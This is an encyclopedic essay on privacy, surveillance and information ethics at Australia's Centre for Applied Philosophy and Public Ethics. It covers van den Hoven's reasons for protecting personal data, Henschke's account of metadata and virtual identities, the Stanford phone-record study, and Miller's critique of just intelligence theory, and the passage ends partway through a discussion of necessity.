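# Surveillance, cybersecurity and information ethics at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics

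## The centre and the case for protecting personal data, 1999 to 2012

The Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE) was an Australian research centre where philosophers worked on practical moral questions about criminal justice, corruption, terrorism, the duties of professionals, and the uses of information technology. It ran from 2000 to the end of 2016.

In October 1999 the Australian Research Council, a federal funding body, granted more than $2.6 million for a national centre based in Canberra, one of 11 chosen from over 90 applications, according to Charles Sturt University's *CSU wins $3.7 million boost for research* (1999). Charles Sturt ran the centre in partnership with the University of Melbourne. The council renewed its support in January 2003 with $2.7 million over three years. By then the centre's research areas included information technology, and it had recently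 analysed electronic corruption in the public sector for a New South Wales anti-corruption commission, according to Charles Sturt University's *$2.7 million for philosophy centre* (2003). That announcement dates the centre to July 2001, but two of the centre's members had given it as their address in December 2000. The Australian National University became a third partner in August 2003, according to Charles Sturt University's *Leading philosopher attracted back to Australia* (2003). Suzanne Uniacke was director from July 2013 until the centre closed in December 2016, and remained at Charles Sturt as a professor of philosophy, as Charles Sturt University's *Suzanne Uniacke* records.

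Seumas Miller directed the centre in its early years, and John Weckert, who works on the ethics of computing, was a colleague there. Jeroen van den Hoven held a chair at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and collaborated with the centre. He and Weckert edited the book that contains his main essay on data protection. He also edited *Designing in Ethics* with Miller and Thomas Pogge, which appears in WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*. His doctoral student Noëmi Huits thanks Miller and Weckert for her visits to the centre in *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (2010). Adam Henschke's book on surveillance and virtual identities followed in 2017.

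### Monitoring at work

The centre's early work on information dealt with the workplace. In *Privacy, the Workplace and the Internet*, Miller and Weckert (2000) discuss employers who monitor their employees' work, email and web use. They hold that privacy is a moral right, so there is a presumption against infringing it. Moral philosophers use "infringe" for overriding a right, perhaps with good reason, and "violate" for overriding it without one. An employer may therefore be justified in monitoring staff, but has to provide the justification.

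Van den Hoven set out the employer's case in its most general form in *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data* (2009), using principal-agent theory from economics. A principal pays an agent to do something but cannot see whether the agent is doing it, so the principal has to bear the cost of monitoring. Van den Hoven thought this need explained the rapid growth of workplace surveillance by logging, cameras, smart badges and black boxes in cars. Employers often add that monitoring is good for employees too. Miller and Weckert examined the supposed benefits to both sides and concluded that many of the common justifications do not survive scrutiny, though they accepted that monitoring is sometimes justified.

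Clarke, Luck and Tuckwell, three philosophers now at Charles Sturt University, have since returned to the question in a talk, *Professionals and the Ethics of Workplace Surveillance*, and in a 2025 article of the same title, which the university's *Our Researchers* includes among their representative publications. By then the technology was known as "bossware", software that counts keystrokes, reads email and measures attention in meetings. The talk cites surveys in which 10 per cent of businesses used it before the pandemic and 30 per cent by 2021. Other surveys from 2021 and 2022 put the figure at 60 or 78 per cent. These figures vary too widely to establish anything more than that use increased, and the highest comes from ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software.

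Clarke and colleagues start from the obligations of doctors, lawyers and psychotherapists, which an employer did not create and cannot cancel, rather than from the employee's privacy. A therapist promises a client confidentiality, and an employer who records the session breaks that promise. A lawyer has to be able to try out bad ideas on a colleague before settling on a good one. Clarke and colleagues therefore propose a principle of "unhindered professionalism," under which an employer ought not to make it significantly harder for professional staff to meet their professional obligations. They derive it from a general duty to let other people do their duty, which they take from Robert Goodin.

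Clarke and colleagues' best case also replies directly to the principal-agent argument. An American employer used productivity points to score its chaplains, who visited dying patients. One chaplain told the *New York Times* about "spiritual care drive-bys", in which looking in on a sleeping patient and having a word with the nurse counted as a visit. The employer had paid to monitor its agents, and the monitoring made their work worse. Clarke and colleagues conclude that metrics should be reliable proxies for what they measure, and that standards of assessment should fit the purpose of the job. This principle protects a psychotherapist but not an Amazon warehouse worker, who was monitored in this way long before the psychotherapist was. Protecting the warehouse worker still requires something like the right that Miller and Weckert defended. Australian law does not reliably provide it. In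 March 2026 the Human Technology Institute (2026) at the University of Technology Sydney found the country's rules on worker surveillance complex, ambiguous and full of important gaps.

### Dropping the question of what privacy is

Miller and Weckert began with an account of privacy and argued from there. Van den Hoven thought this was the wrong place to begin. Scholars have proposed many definitions of privacy since Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in 1890, but they agree on little except that it is important and hard to define. Van den Hoven compared the search for a definition to epistemology, where philosophers spent decades looking for the necessary and sufficient conditions for "John knows that p" without agreeing on an answer. That did little harm, since few urgent decisions depend on a definition of knowledge. But hospitals, tax offices and software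 engineers have to decide now who may see which records.

He also has a political reason. Arguments about privacy tend to turn into arguments between liberals, who stress the individual's right, and communitarians, who stress that anonymity shelters people who take the benefits of a society without contributing to it. The two sides rely on different conceptions of the self, and they are unlikely to settle soon which is correct. So he asks instead what moral reasons there are to protect personal data. He wants this to be the same kind of question as why we protect nuclear reactors, medieval manuscripts, babies and bird sanctuaries. We restrict access to all of them, for different reasons, without a general theory of what they have in common.

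An example from the Netherlands shows why the change of question is useful. During the Second World War, the occupying Nazis found a well-organised population register that helped them locate and deport Dutch Jews. Van den Hoven remarks that it would be strange to describe this as a violation of the Jews' privacy. It is better described as murderers getting hold of badly protected data.

The new question needs its own definition, that of personal data. The European directive of 1995 covered information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Van den Hoven finds this too narrow if it is read as covering only descriptions used with a particular individual in mind. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. Someone may use "the owner of a blue Ford in this postcode" *referentially*, with a certain person in mind, or *attributively*, meaning the owner, whoever that is.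 Marketers and security agencies mostly use descriptions attributively. They open a file on no one in particular and add descriptions until the file fits exactly one person. For example, a priest at a party might mention that the first person who ever confessed to him confessed to a murder, and a guest who arrives later might say that he was the first to confess to the priest. Together the remarks reveal that the guest confessed to a murder, though neither does so alone. Van den Hoven therefore wants protection to cover all "identity-relevant information", even if it looks anonymous at the time.

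Two kinds of data that became central to later debates about state surveillance fit this description. *Metadata* are data about a communication, such as who called whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. *Bulk data* are large sets of personal data, mostly about people whom nobody suspects of anything. An agency that searches bulk data for a pattern is looking for a person under an attributive description. Van den Hoven observes that it makes sense to protect even data that no one can yet interpret, because new tools or a second data set may give them a meaning later. For example, phone records that meant nothing to anyone when the company stored them can later be used to work out who someone's friends are.

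### Four reasons

The reason for protecting personal data that needs the least philosophical argument is to prevent harm. Thieves use personal data to empty bank accounts, and stalkers use it to find their victims. Van den Hoven calls this information-based harm and appeals to John Stuart Mill's principle that preventing harm to others can justify limits on liberty. He compares personal information to guns and ammunition, because restricting access limits everyone's freedom somewhat but makes it less likely that someone gets hurt. As in debates over gun control, the difficulty is deciding how much freedom to give up for a given reduction in risk. The comparison does not settle this, and most people who look up information about someone else mean no harm. His broad notion of harm also includes the gradual ruin of a reputation by scraps of information released over years, and classification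 that lowers a person's chances, as when an employer passes over an applicant who has been labelled a Muslim.

*Informational inequality* concerns the terms on which people trade their data. A customer who buys a coffee also hands over a record of the purchase, which has a market value. Van den Hoven objects that many customers do not know they are selling their data, cannot tell what they have agreed to, and are in no position to get a fair price. He does not object to the sale itself, and his remedy is a fair and transparent market. Inequality alone could therefore never justify a ban on the trade, because the objection would no longer apply if customers understood the deal and got a good price.

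*Informational injustice* is the most original of the four, and van den Hoven had been working towards it for years, in *Privacy and the Varieties of Moral Wrong-doing in an Information Age* (1997) and *Privacy or Informational Injustice?* (1999). The idea comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer argued, against John Rawls, that no single list of basic goods with one rule for distributing them suits all of social life. Goods get their meaning from the practices they belong to, and that meaning determines how they should be distributed. Medical treatment should go to those who need it, political office to those who win elections, and money should change hands by free exchange. Injustice arises when people can use one good to obtain the others, as when money buys votes, degrees and a place at the front of the hospital queue. Walzer's remedy is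 to block such exchanges and keep the spheres separate.

Van den Hoven applies this to information. People are mostly content for doctors to use their medical data, and even for researchers to use them to cure strangers, but they object when lenders use the same data to decide whether to give them a mortgage. He thinks that what we call an invasion of privacy is often the improper transfer of data from one sphere to another. Such a transfer can be improper even when it does no harm. In his example, a librarian who has seen your cholesterol results recommends a book of low-fat recipes. The advice is out of place even though it may do you good.

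The weak point of this approach is how it sets the borders between spheres. Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of "contextual integrity" also judges a flow of information by the norms of its context, doesn't explain where one context stops and the next starts, and van den Hoven says that without such an account the idea of separate spheres is practically empty. He proposes drawing each border case by case, by listing what each party may, must or must not do with the data. This makes a border precise once people have agreed on it, but it gives them less help in reaching agreement, because Walzer's method relies on shared understandings and the hard cases are those where people no longer share them.

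The last reason is *moral autonomy*, the capacity to shape one's own moral life and to present oneself to others as one sees fit. Van den Hoven draws on David Velleman, for whom being a person involves managing what one shows of oneself. When others judge someone from a file, he may come to see himself as they do, or may behave so as to fit the file. However many descriptions of a person a database holds, they leave out what that person hopes for, is ashamed of or is trying to become. Treating the file as the person therefore shows a lack of modesty about what one can know of someone else. Huits develops this side of the argument, worrying that institutions that rate people as likely defaulters or offenders leave them fighting their own profiles.

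Van den Hoven says that liberals and communitarians can both accept three of the four arguments, those from harm, inequality and injustice. He says the argument from autonomy relies on the liberal picture of a self that decides what to make of itself, which communitarians dispute.

### A test result that travels

Suppose a woman who feels well has a blood test that shows a raised risk of heart disease. The laboratory sends the result to her doctor. None of the four reasons counts against this disclosure, because the result stays in the sphere it came from and serves the purpose for which she gave the blood.

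Next the result reaches an insurer, because she signed a form that allowed her doctor to release it. Inequality applies because she probably did not read the clause, would not have understood how far it went, and could not have had it removed. Injustice applies because the insurer now uses data she gave up for treatment to set a price. If the insurer turns her down, there is also harm in van den Hoven's wide sense. But the insurer can draw a reply from van den Hoven's own essay, which grants that companies have prudential reasons to want information about the people they deal with. An insurer that may not see the result knows less about the risk than its customer does, so it too faces an inequality. That leaves injustice, which depends on whether one thinks of health insurance as commerce or as a part of medicine. Societies differ on that, so the theory gives different answers in different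 places. Walzer would readily accept this, but a regulator who has to write one rule for an international insurer might not.

Then the insurer passes the result to a company where she has applied for a job. She had no part in this transaction, so her complaint is now the simpler one that nobody asked her, rather than one about bargaining. The injustice is clearest here, because a job should depend on whether she can do the work, and the test was never meant to show that. If she does not get the job, she is also harmed. She loses some autonomy too, because the interviewer already thinks of her as a future heart patient before they meet, and she can no longer decide whether and how to bring it up. Suppose instead that the company is kind, hires her and quietly gives her lighter duties. The harm is then doubtful or gone, but the injustice and the affront to autonomy remain, as with the librarian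 and the recipes.

### Building the answer into the system

If the wrongs are this specific, the protection can be too. Van den Hoven suggests replacing debate about "the privacy issue in health care" with the question of which hospital staff may do what to which types of record. A janitor may not print a patient's file, for example, and a nurse may not alter a laboratory result. Engineers can write these rules into the table of permissions that the software checks before it opens a record. He worked with Vincent Wiegel and Gert-Jan Lokhorst on a logic for stating such rules so that a program can apply them. For the blood test, the table would let the treating doctor read the result but give the insurer no way to request it.

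The general idea is to build moral values into a technology early, while its design can still be changed. James Moor, one of the founders of computer ethics, had said that new computing leaves us with a "policy vacuum", in which no one knows what the rules should be. In *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*, van den Hoven adds a "design vacuum", in which we do not know which systems to build or which lines of code to write. Software carries its makers' values whether or not they thought about them, so leaving ethics until later means accepting whatever values they happened to put in. Van den Hoven (2017) is blunter about the alternatives in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, saying that legislation tends to come too late and codes of conduct are too weak.

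Legislators have partly come to accept this. Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires data protection "by design" and "by default". Van den Hoven and three co-authors note this requirement in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Privacy and Information Technology*.

The example shows two limits of design. A table of permissions can enforce a border between medicine and insurance, but someone must first decide where that border is, without help from the software. The table also protects only the records it covers. An insurer that cannot open the test result may still be able to guess it from the woman's shopping and searches. Van den Hoven's broad definition of identity-relevant information includes those data, so they are protected in principle, but a hospital's access table cannot restrict who sees them.

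### Whether the list leaves privacy out

An old objection to accounts of this kind is that they list what tends to go wrong when privacy is lost (harms, unfair bargains, crossed borders and thwarted self-presentation) but leave out the loss itself. The objection comes from philosophers who hold that privacy matters in itself. They disagree with reductionists such as Judith Jarvis Thomson. As *The right to privacy unveiled* puts the reductionist position, the right to privacy is only a bundle of property rights and rights over one's own person, and explains nothing that those rights don't.

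Van den Hoven's first answer is that he was never offering an analysis of privacy. One can say what is wrong with the insurer's conduct and stay neutral on whether privacy has a value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places his work among "cluster accounts", according to which appeals to privacy rest on several related moral claims with no single core. His second, more ambitious answer is that the search for one master value is a mistake. He writes that privacy violations include wrongs as different as assault, theft, discrimination, economic disadvantage and loss of autonomy, and that we need all of these vocabularies to describe them. This is persuasive against the view that privacy is about one thing, but much less so against the view that privacy is one valuable thing among many, since a pluralist about value has no reason to exclude it.

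Van den Hoven's reasons can be tested on a watcher who does nothing with what he sees. A hospital clerk with every right to open the filing system reads the woman's record out of curiosity, tells no one, and never thinks of it again. She never finds out. Most people would say that he has wronged her, though there is no harm and no bargain between them. Arguably he has crossed a border, since idle curiosity is no part of the medical sphere, but the data have not gone anywhere or left her worse off, and it is hard to say why this border matters unless the record was hers to keep private. Autonomy explains the wrong better, because van den Hoven's point about modesty, that it is disrespectful to suppose one knows a person from her file, does not depend on her finding out. But it faults the clerk for presuming to know her, and he may have looked without presuming anything. Autonomy is also the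 one reason on the list that van den Hoven admits not everyone shares. The three reasons that liberals and communitarians can agree on deal well with the insurer and the employer, but they mostly fail to explain what the clerk did wrong.

He could add to the list. The encyclopedia entry describes a newer view, built on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of domination, that it is bad to be in someone's power even if he never uses it, as it is bad to be the slave of a kind master. This would explain what is wrong with a company or a state keeping a detailed file on everyone, even if it never uses the information. It explains less well what the clerk did wrong, unless what he read gives him power over her. A list that can grow in this way is hard to refute, and it suits a committee that has to write a hospital's access rules quickly. But someone who wants to know why the clerk should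 not have opened the file will probably still want an account of privacy.

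## Henschke's book on surveillance and virtual identities, 2017

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had given to journalists. Two of the programmes they described dominated the debate that followed. One collected telephone metadata in bulk. Phone companies handed over the numbers, time and length of their customers' calls, including calls between Americans who were not suspected of anything. Through the other programme, PRISM, the NSA obtained content, including emails, chats, photographs and stored files, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook to monitor foreigners outside the United States.

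Officials defended the phone programme by saying that it left out the content of calls. President Obama said the NSA was "not looking at content", and Senator Dianne Feinstein told reporters that "this is just metadata", as Mutchler (2014) notes in *MetaPhone*. Critics have since called this defence the "appeal to metadata", a label that *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* uses.

In *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017), Henschke set out to explain why such data matter morally even if each item is as harmless as the officials said. He finished the book at the Australian National University's National Security College, but he did most of the research for a doctorate at CAPPE, with Weckert as his main supervisor. Macnish (2018), reviewing the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reports that the agencies' supporters call metadata both innocuous and crucial to understanding terrorist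 networks. These claims are hard to reconcile, because call records that can show who belongs to a terrorist cell can also show who belongs to a mosque or a trade union.

### Where existing theories run out

In the first part of the book, Henschke argues that simple ethical theories fail when applied to innocuous rather than intimate information. He names two difficulties, a "problem of insignificance" for simple consequentialism and a "problem of involvement" for simple appeals to autonomy. A consequentialist would find no harm in recording that a phone in Canberra rang a hardware store at 10.14, and a thousand such records would seem just as harmless. An appeal to autonomy does little better, since few people want to control such a record. Henschke's bibliography includes work by the philosopher Samantha Brennan on a similar problem, "micro-inequities", which are slights that look trivial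 individually but can together hold back a career.

Henschke passes over most of the long debate about what privacy means. He thinks accounts built on a single concept cannot recognise the moral weight of innocuous information. He draws on Daniel Solove, who treats privacy as a family of related problems, and on Nissenbaum and van den Hoven, and arrives at a pluralist view of privacy as a cluster of related conceptions. On this view, a record can raise a privacy question because of where it goes or what it is combined with, even if nobody objected to it in its original setting.

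Macnish sees problems in all three of these writers and wanted Henschke to criticise them more. At least one problem carries over into Henschke's theory. Nissenbaum and van den Hoven both rely on borders between contexts, but a phone record doesn't clearly belong to one context. A call to a clinic is both a commercial matter between a customer and a phone company and the start of a medical consultation. Macnish adds that the resulting theory covers only information and secrecy, and so falls short of a full account of privacy. This limit matters less for phone records, because they are information.

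Property looks like a more promising basis for a complaint, since people often speak of "my data". Henschke begins by asking who owns footage from security cameras. John Locke held that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, as a farmer does with a field. Applied to a phone record, this seems to favour the company, whose equipment made the record, over the customer, who only dialled. Henschke's more basic objection is that Locke does not clearly explain how anyone could be the first occupant of data and remain so, which leaves it unclear how labour could give anyone a right to data.

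Henschke develops Hegel's idea that nobody should lack the opportunity to possess what they need to realise themselves as individuals. Macnish calls this idea something of an afterthought. Henschke does not rely on Hegel's main doctrine, which also depends on first occupancy. On Henschke's view, a claim to information depends much more on what the information means for the person it describes than on who produced it.

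This strongly supports a customer who wants a copy of the fitness data that the maker of her wristband holds about her. Wearable health devices are the main case in Henschke's later chapter on individuals. It is less clear how the same idea obliges the maker to delete its own copy, because two parties can possess the same file, whereas two people cannot both farm a field as sole owner. The customer's opportunity to possess her file is complete once she has it. To stop the maker from using its copy, she also needs the claim to privacy.

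### How records become a picture of someone

The second part explains how a collection of records becomes information about a person. Henschke draws on Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, to develop this explanation in stages. Data are the raw pieces, syntax is the set of rules for arranging them, and semantics is what the arrangement means. That meaning depends partly on what else the reader knows. Henschke gives the example of the "aggression gene", a genetic variant that some studies associate with violence. One reader sees a laboratory result showing the variant as a detail of body chemistry, while another, who has read a study in Henschke's bibliography linking the variant to gang membership and weapon use, may take the same result as a reason to watch a young man.

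A view of who someone is also affects how people interpret information about them. Henschke's example is a security camera operator, who forms a view of someone from what is on the screens, which then affects what the operator sees next. Henschke calls this a dyad of identity and information, in which each shapes the other. The psychology research he lists includes a 2004 paper by Jennifer Eberhardt and co-authors, who found that people recognised blurred pictures of weapons sooner after exposure to Black faces. If a profile starts with a wrong guess, people may therefore interpret later information as confirming it.

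Henschke calls the resulting picture a *virtual identity*. He concedes that collecting trivial pieces of information would be morally harmless if each piece were isolated and had only the meaning we give it. He rejects the appeal to metadata because, he argues, the pieces do not stay isolated.

### The argument and a short list of calls

Put in order, the argument of the book runs as follows.

1. A single item of metadata reveals little about the person it concerns, and taken alone it may give that person no ground for complaint.
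2. Collectors combine the items, and the combination can carry a meaning that no item had.
3. The product is a virtual identity. It depicts a particular person, and it can be intimate even though none of its ingredients was.
4. Other people act on it. It can change someone's chances in life without their knowledge and in ways they cannot control.
5. The person therefore has a moral interest in it, which Henschke divides into claims of privacy, claims of ownership and claims of "basic recognition".
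6. Whoever collects the items must justify the virtual identity that they make possible, and cannot do so by showing that each item is innocuous. Designers should take the same point into account when they build the system.

"Basic recognition" brings to mind a distinction Stephen Darwall draws in a paper that Henschke lists. We can respect people for what they have done well, or we can respect them by giving proper weight to the fact that they are persons. Someone who deals with a profile and forgets the person behind it fails to show the second kind of respect, even if the profile is flattering.

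Real phone records from a Stanford University study illustrate the steps. In three weeks one volunteer, whom Mutchler calls Participant D, rang a home improvement store, some locksmiths, a dealer in hydroponics (equipment for growing plants without soil) and a head shop, which sells pipes and other gear for smoking cannabis. Millions of people ring hardware stores, a call to a locksmith may mean a lost key, and people use hydroponics to grow tomatoes. The call to the head shop is a little more revealing, but many of its customers only smoke. Together the calls suggest someone who is setting up a locked room to grow marijuana, though no single record does.

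The researchers chose not to ask Participant D whether it was true. For Henschke's purposes, the virtual identity exists either way. If it is true, the police or a landlord may learn something the volunteer told nobody, and if it is false, they may still act on it without giving the volunteer a chance to mention the tomatoes. The answer based on ownership is less certain, because each record describes a shop as well as a customer, and the shop may also have a claim to it.

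Henschke concludes that surveillance needs justification, but he does not propose abolishing it. He opens his last chapter with a section called "Surveillance Is Good", then asks what purpose using personal information serves in a given case. In the chapter on institutions, he returns to Snowden and weighs harms, benefits and how they fall on different people. He recommends that designers use value-sensitive design, the practice of building values into a system early, which van den Hoven also defends. If the wrong arises when records are combined, a system needs rules about combining them, because a rule about who may open each record will not prevent it.

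One technique of this kind is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a database's answers so that they barely depend on any one person. *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) explains it with salaries. Anyone who knows a newsroom's average pay just before and just after a reporter resigns can work out the reporter's salary, but adding a little noise to both averages prevents this. In January 2016, Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his team published algorithms that search a network of contacts for suspects while protecting everyone else in this way. Kearns pointed out that this works only if the agencies and companies that hold the data choose to adopt it.

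### What phone records reveal

Step 2 is partly a factual claim. When the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the NSA programme in court, Judge William Pauley dismissed the possible inferences from call records as a "parade of horribles". Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell at Stanford tested whether such inferences could be drawn. They built an Android app, MetaPhone, that sent them volunteers' call and text logs without the content, and published their final results in May 2016. Akpan reports that 823 adults supplied records of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts, involving 62,229 different numbers.

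To find out whose numbers these were, the researchers first took 30,000 at random and matched 32 per cent to a person or business through Facebook, Yelp and Google Places. When they added 70 minutes of Google searches and a $19.95 public records service, they could identify 82 per cent. They also identified volunteers' romantic partners, with 80 per cent accuracy from the volume of calls and 76 per cent from texts.

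The team drew sensitive inferences by identifying who owned the phone numbers that volunteers called. Mutchler reports interim results from 546 volunteers, of whom 57 per cent had called a health service at least once, 40 per cent a financial service and 8 per cent a religious organisation. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, then had brief calls with a laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The team inferred that this volunteer had a heart condition and that another owned a semi-automatic rifle, and confirmed both from public sources.

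These cases show that such guesses can be right, but not how often. The researchers picked striking cases, and they left three of the five in the interim report unconfirmed. Religion was the only sensitive trait for which they scored their guesses across a group. They assumed that people belonged to the religion whose organisations they phoned most, and were right for 11 of 15 volunteers. With so few people, guessing the most common religion for everyone might have done about as well. The researchers themselves called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016).

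The study also shows that Henschke concedes more than he needs to. One volunteer had a long early-morning call with her sister and two days later made several calls to a branch of Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortions. An observer learns more from the sequence than from any part of it, but the calls to the clinic were already sensitive, as are calls to Alcoholics Anonymous or a divorce lawyer. Step 1 is therefore false for many records, and the official defence fails even before anyone combines them. The European Union's Court of Justice went further in its *Tele2 and Watson* judgment, quoted in *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), where the court held that metadata allow a profile "no less sensitive" than the content of communications.

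Newer work extends both halves of the point. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which concerns metadata in the strict sense, describes an attack on encrypted conversations with AI chatbots. An eavesdropper who cannot read the messages infers their topic from the size and timing of the data packets. The tests covered 28 commercial models, and the topic to detect was the legality of money laundering.

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, instead tested what combining different kinds of data reveals. With permission from 465 volunteers, their app collected contacts, calendar entries, current location and up to ten photos, and language models then profiled each phone's owner. The models could often make accurate and invasive inferences about the volunteers and people they knew. Contact lists were useful partly because people record how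 they know someone, for example by adding "Tinder" after a full name. The study shows that software can now combine such data, which the Stanford team had done partly by hand. It does not show what call records alone reveal, because much of the data was content.

A defender of the NSA could accept all of this but reply that storing records is not the same as combining them, and that the agency built no virtual identity for people unconnected to a suspect because analysts never looked at their records. But the connection was loose, since the rules in force in 2016 let analysts examine everyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning the people the suspect called and the people they called in turn. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) reports the Stanford team's estimate that one suspect would bring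 in about 25,000 people. Akpan puts the figure at 20 million under an earlier rule of three hops.

To cover people whose records nobody ever examines, Henschke needs the further claim that making a virtual identity possible matters even if no one builds it. In *Privacy, the Internet of Things and State Surveillance* (2020), he took up the related question of how to understand privacy when no human handles the data.

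### Surveillance studies and the charge of obviousness

Macnish calls the book the first serious, full-length philosophical examination of surveillance, but complains that it ignores the field of surveillance studies. Scholars in that field already called a virtual identity a "data double". Henschke does not engage with David Lyon or Gary Marx, who had written on the ethics of surveillance. Henschke also treats surveillance as a way of finding things out, leaving aside Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, who saw it as a means of control. The book's bibliography indeed has no entry for Deleuze.

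The neglect of control is a more serious fault than the missing name for a concept, which is a small one, because it concerns people whom the argument from virtual identities does not cover. For example, a woman who knows that the state keeps call records may decide not to ring a clinic. Surveillance has then changed what she does, even though there is no record of the call and nobody has combined data into a picture of her that she could object to.

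Macnish also says that the harms Henschke identifies are not particularly novel, and that many social scientists will find them too obvious to need the support of a theory of information. The book has a better answer to this criticism. As Macnish says, Henschke wants to explain why we should take the harms seriously when they arise from acts that each look trivial and justifiable. The harms were not obvious to Judge Pauley or to the senator who said "just metadata", and a longer list of them would not have persuaded either man while he believed that the records were innocuous.

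## Miller on intelligence collection and bulk data after Snowden

Van den Hoven declined to define privacy, and his list of reasons left it unclear what the curious hospital clerk did wrong. In *Privacy and Confidentiality*, Miller and the computer scientist Terry Bossomaier (2024) describe privacy as a right that people hold against other people, organisations and governments. It covers the possession of information about a person, the tracking of their movements, and the interception of what they write and say. Much of the right is control over whom to let into this private sphere and what those people may do with what they find there. This control is part of autonomy, the right to decide what to think and do.

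On this account, the clerk wronged the patient even though she never found out, because it was for her to decide who read her record. In a note in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, Miller (2021) remarks that someone can arguably violate a right to privacy without doing harm, and gives the example of a victim who never learns of the violation.

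Miller and Bossomaier call privacy a "constitutive human good", rather than something good only as a means. Nobody can plan without some freedom from the attention of others, and a rival who knows a plan in advance can defeat it. Voters also need privacy, which is why a voting booth should not have a camera in it. Anonymity means that people in one setting do not know who someone is in another. An undercover police officer may depend on it to stay alive, since a gang with facial recognition software could match his face to an old police college graduation photograph. But anonymity is good only as a means, and online bullies rely on it too. Miller and Bossomaier rate secrecy no higher than anonymity, because it so often hides incompetence, corruption and abuse.

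Misuse cannot distinguish anonymity and secrecy from privacy, because people misuse privacy as well. Their own example of what secrecy conceals, child sexual abuse, mostly happens among relatives and family friends. The argument therefore has to rest on the tie between privacy and autonomy, and the voting booth is an awkward example of that tie. Everyone may know that a woman voted, but the ballot hides which paper was hers, and that looks like anonymity. Anonymity is more than a convenience if democracy cannot do without it.

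Privacy is not an absolute right, so Miller keeps the distinction from his early work with Weckert between infringing it and violating it. Police who read a suspect's email with proper authority and on reasonable suspicion infringe his privacy without violating it. They need a stronger reason to access some kinds of data than others. Miller and Bossomaier think that people have a stronger right over their DNA profile than over their salary details, because DNA is central to who someone is. They also consider the harm that disclosure could do.

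### Spying by the rules of war

Several writers have used just war theory, the traditional conditions for starting and fighting a war, to decide when a state has enough reason to spy. War and spying both involve acts that ordinary morality forbids, so the conditions that justify killing might, if adapted, justify lying and eavesdropping. Ross Bellaby, who writes on the ethics of intelligence, and Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, have both defended versions of this "just intelligence theory". Miller compares it with just war theory roughly as follows.

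| Condition | War | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Self-defence against military aggression | Helping to remove a threat to national security |
| Right intention | Using force only to end the aggression | Spying only to help remove the threat |
| Legitimate authority | Fighting under a legitimate political authority | Spying under a legitimate political authority |
| Last resort | No other means of defence | No other means of removing the threat |
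| Chance of success | A reasonable chance of winning | A reasonable chance of helping to remove the threat |
| Consequences | Probably better than not fighting | Probably better than not spying |
| Conduct | Target only combatants, use no more force than winning requires, cause no disproportionate harm | Target only legitimate subjects, collect no more than the purpose requires, cause no disproportionate harm |

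The row on conduct contains the principles of discrimination, necessity and proportionality. The other rows concern the decision to begin.

Miller objects that spying is an attempt to find something out, so nobody can fully weigh its moral costs and benefits beforehand. He imagines an intelligence unit that wants to know whether a terrorist group can build a radiological "dirty" bomb. The unit persuades a disaffected member to find out, at serious risk to his life. He learns that the group has neither the capability nor plans to acquire it, but he arouses suspicion and the group murders him. Had the unit left him alone, he would be alive and there would still be no bomb, but the unit could not have known this beforehand because the group's capability was what it sent him to investigate.

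Commanders in war also act without knowing the outcome, and a unit can at least weigh the chances. Suppose it puts the chance that the group can build the bomb at one in a hundred, and thinks that the bomb would kill a thousand people and that a warning would give an even chance of stopping it. If the informant can reliably find out whether the group can build it, sending him saves five lives on average, at serious risk to his own. But this estimate depends on the figure of one in a hundred, and the unit sends him because it has no firm figure. Miller is right that the assessment is incomplete, but it can still be better than none.

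The condition of last resort is more obviously a problem, because a state should go to war only when nothing else will do, but it needs intelligence to know whether anything else will do. Intelligence collection is therefore usually a first resort. It also continues through peace and war, which makes it hard to separate rules for starting it from rules for conducting it. The theories do share some conditions, such as legitimate authority and a reasonable chance of success, but Miller finds these so general that a conscientious person could apply them to opening a franchise.

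The theory's defenders had anticipated some of this. Bellaby acknowledges the paradox that agencies must collect intelligence to establish the just cause for collecting it. His answer is a "ladder of escalation", on which a more harmful method needs a stronger justification. An agency can begin with methods that harm hardly anyone, and what it learns may justify more harmful ones. Omand compares the theory's two parts to a law and its application, which gives them separate functions even if spying never stops.

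These answers save more of the theory than Miller allows. Intelligence as a whole is a first resort, but bugging someone's bedroom need not be, and the ladder in effect makes the most harmful methods something like a last resort. Miller replies that an official can judge how intrusive a method is but not what it will yield, and so cannot tell how far up the ladder he may go. This is a serious difficulty in the informant's case, but it matters much less near the bottom of the ladder, where a mistake does little harm.

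### What makes a method necessary

Miller keeps discrimination, necessity and proportionality, but he changes what they require. Suppose an officer could get the information he wants about a suspected terrorist either by collecting the metadata from the suspect's phone or by hiding miniature cameras and listening devices in the suspect's home. Miller points out that neither method is necessary, since the other would work. Most people would say that the officer should use the metadata because the cameras are unnecessary. But if being unnecessary ruled a method out, the officer could not use the metadata either.

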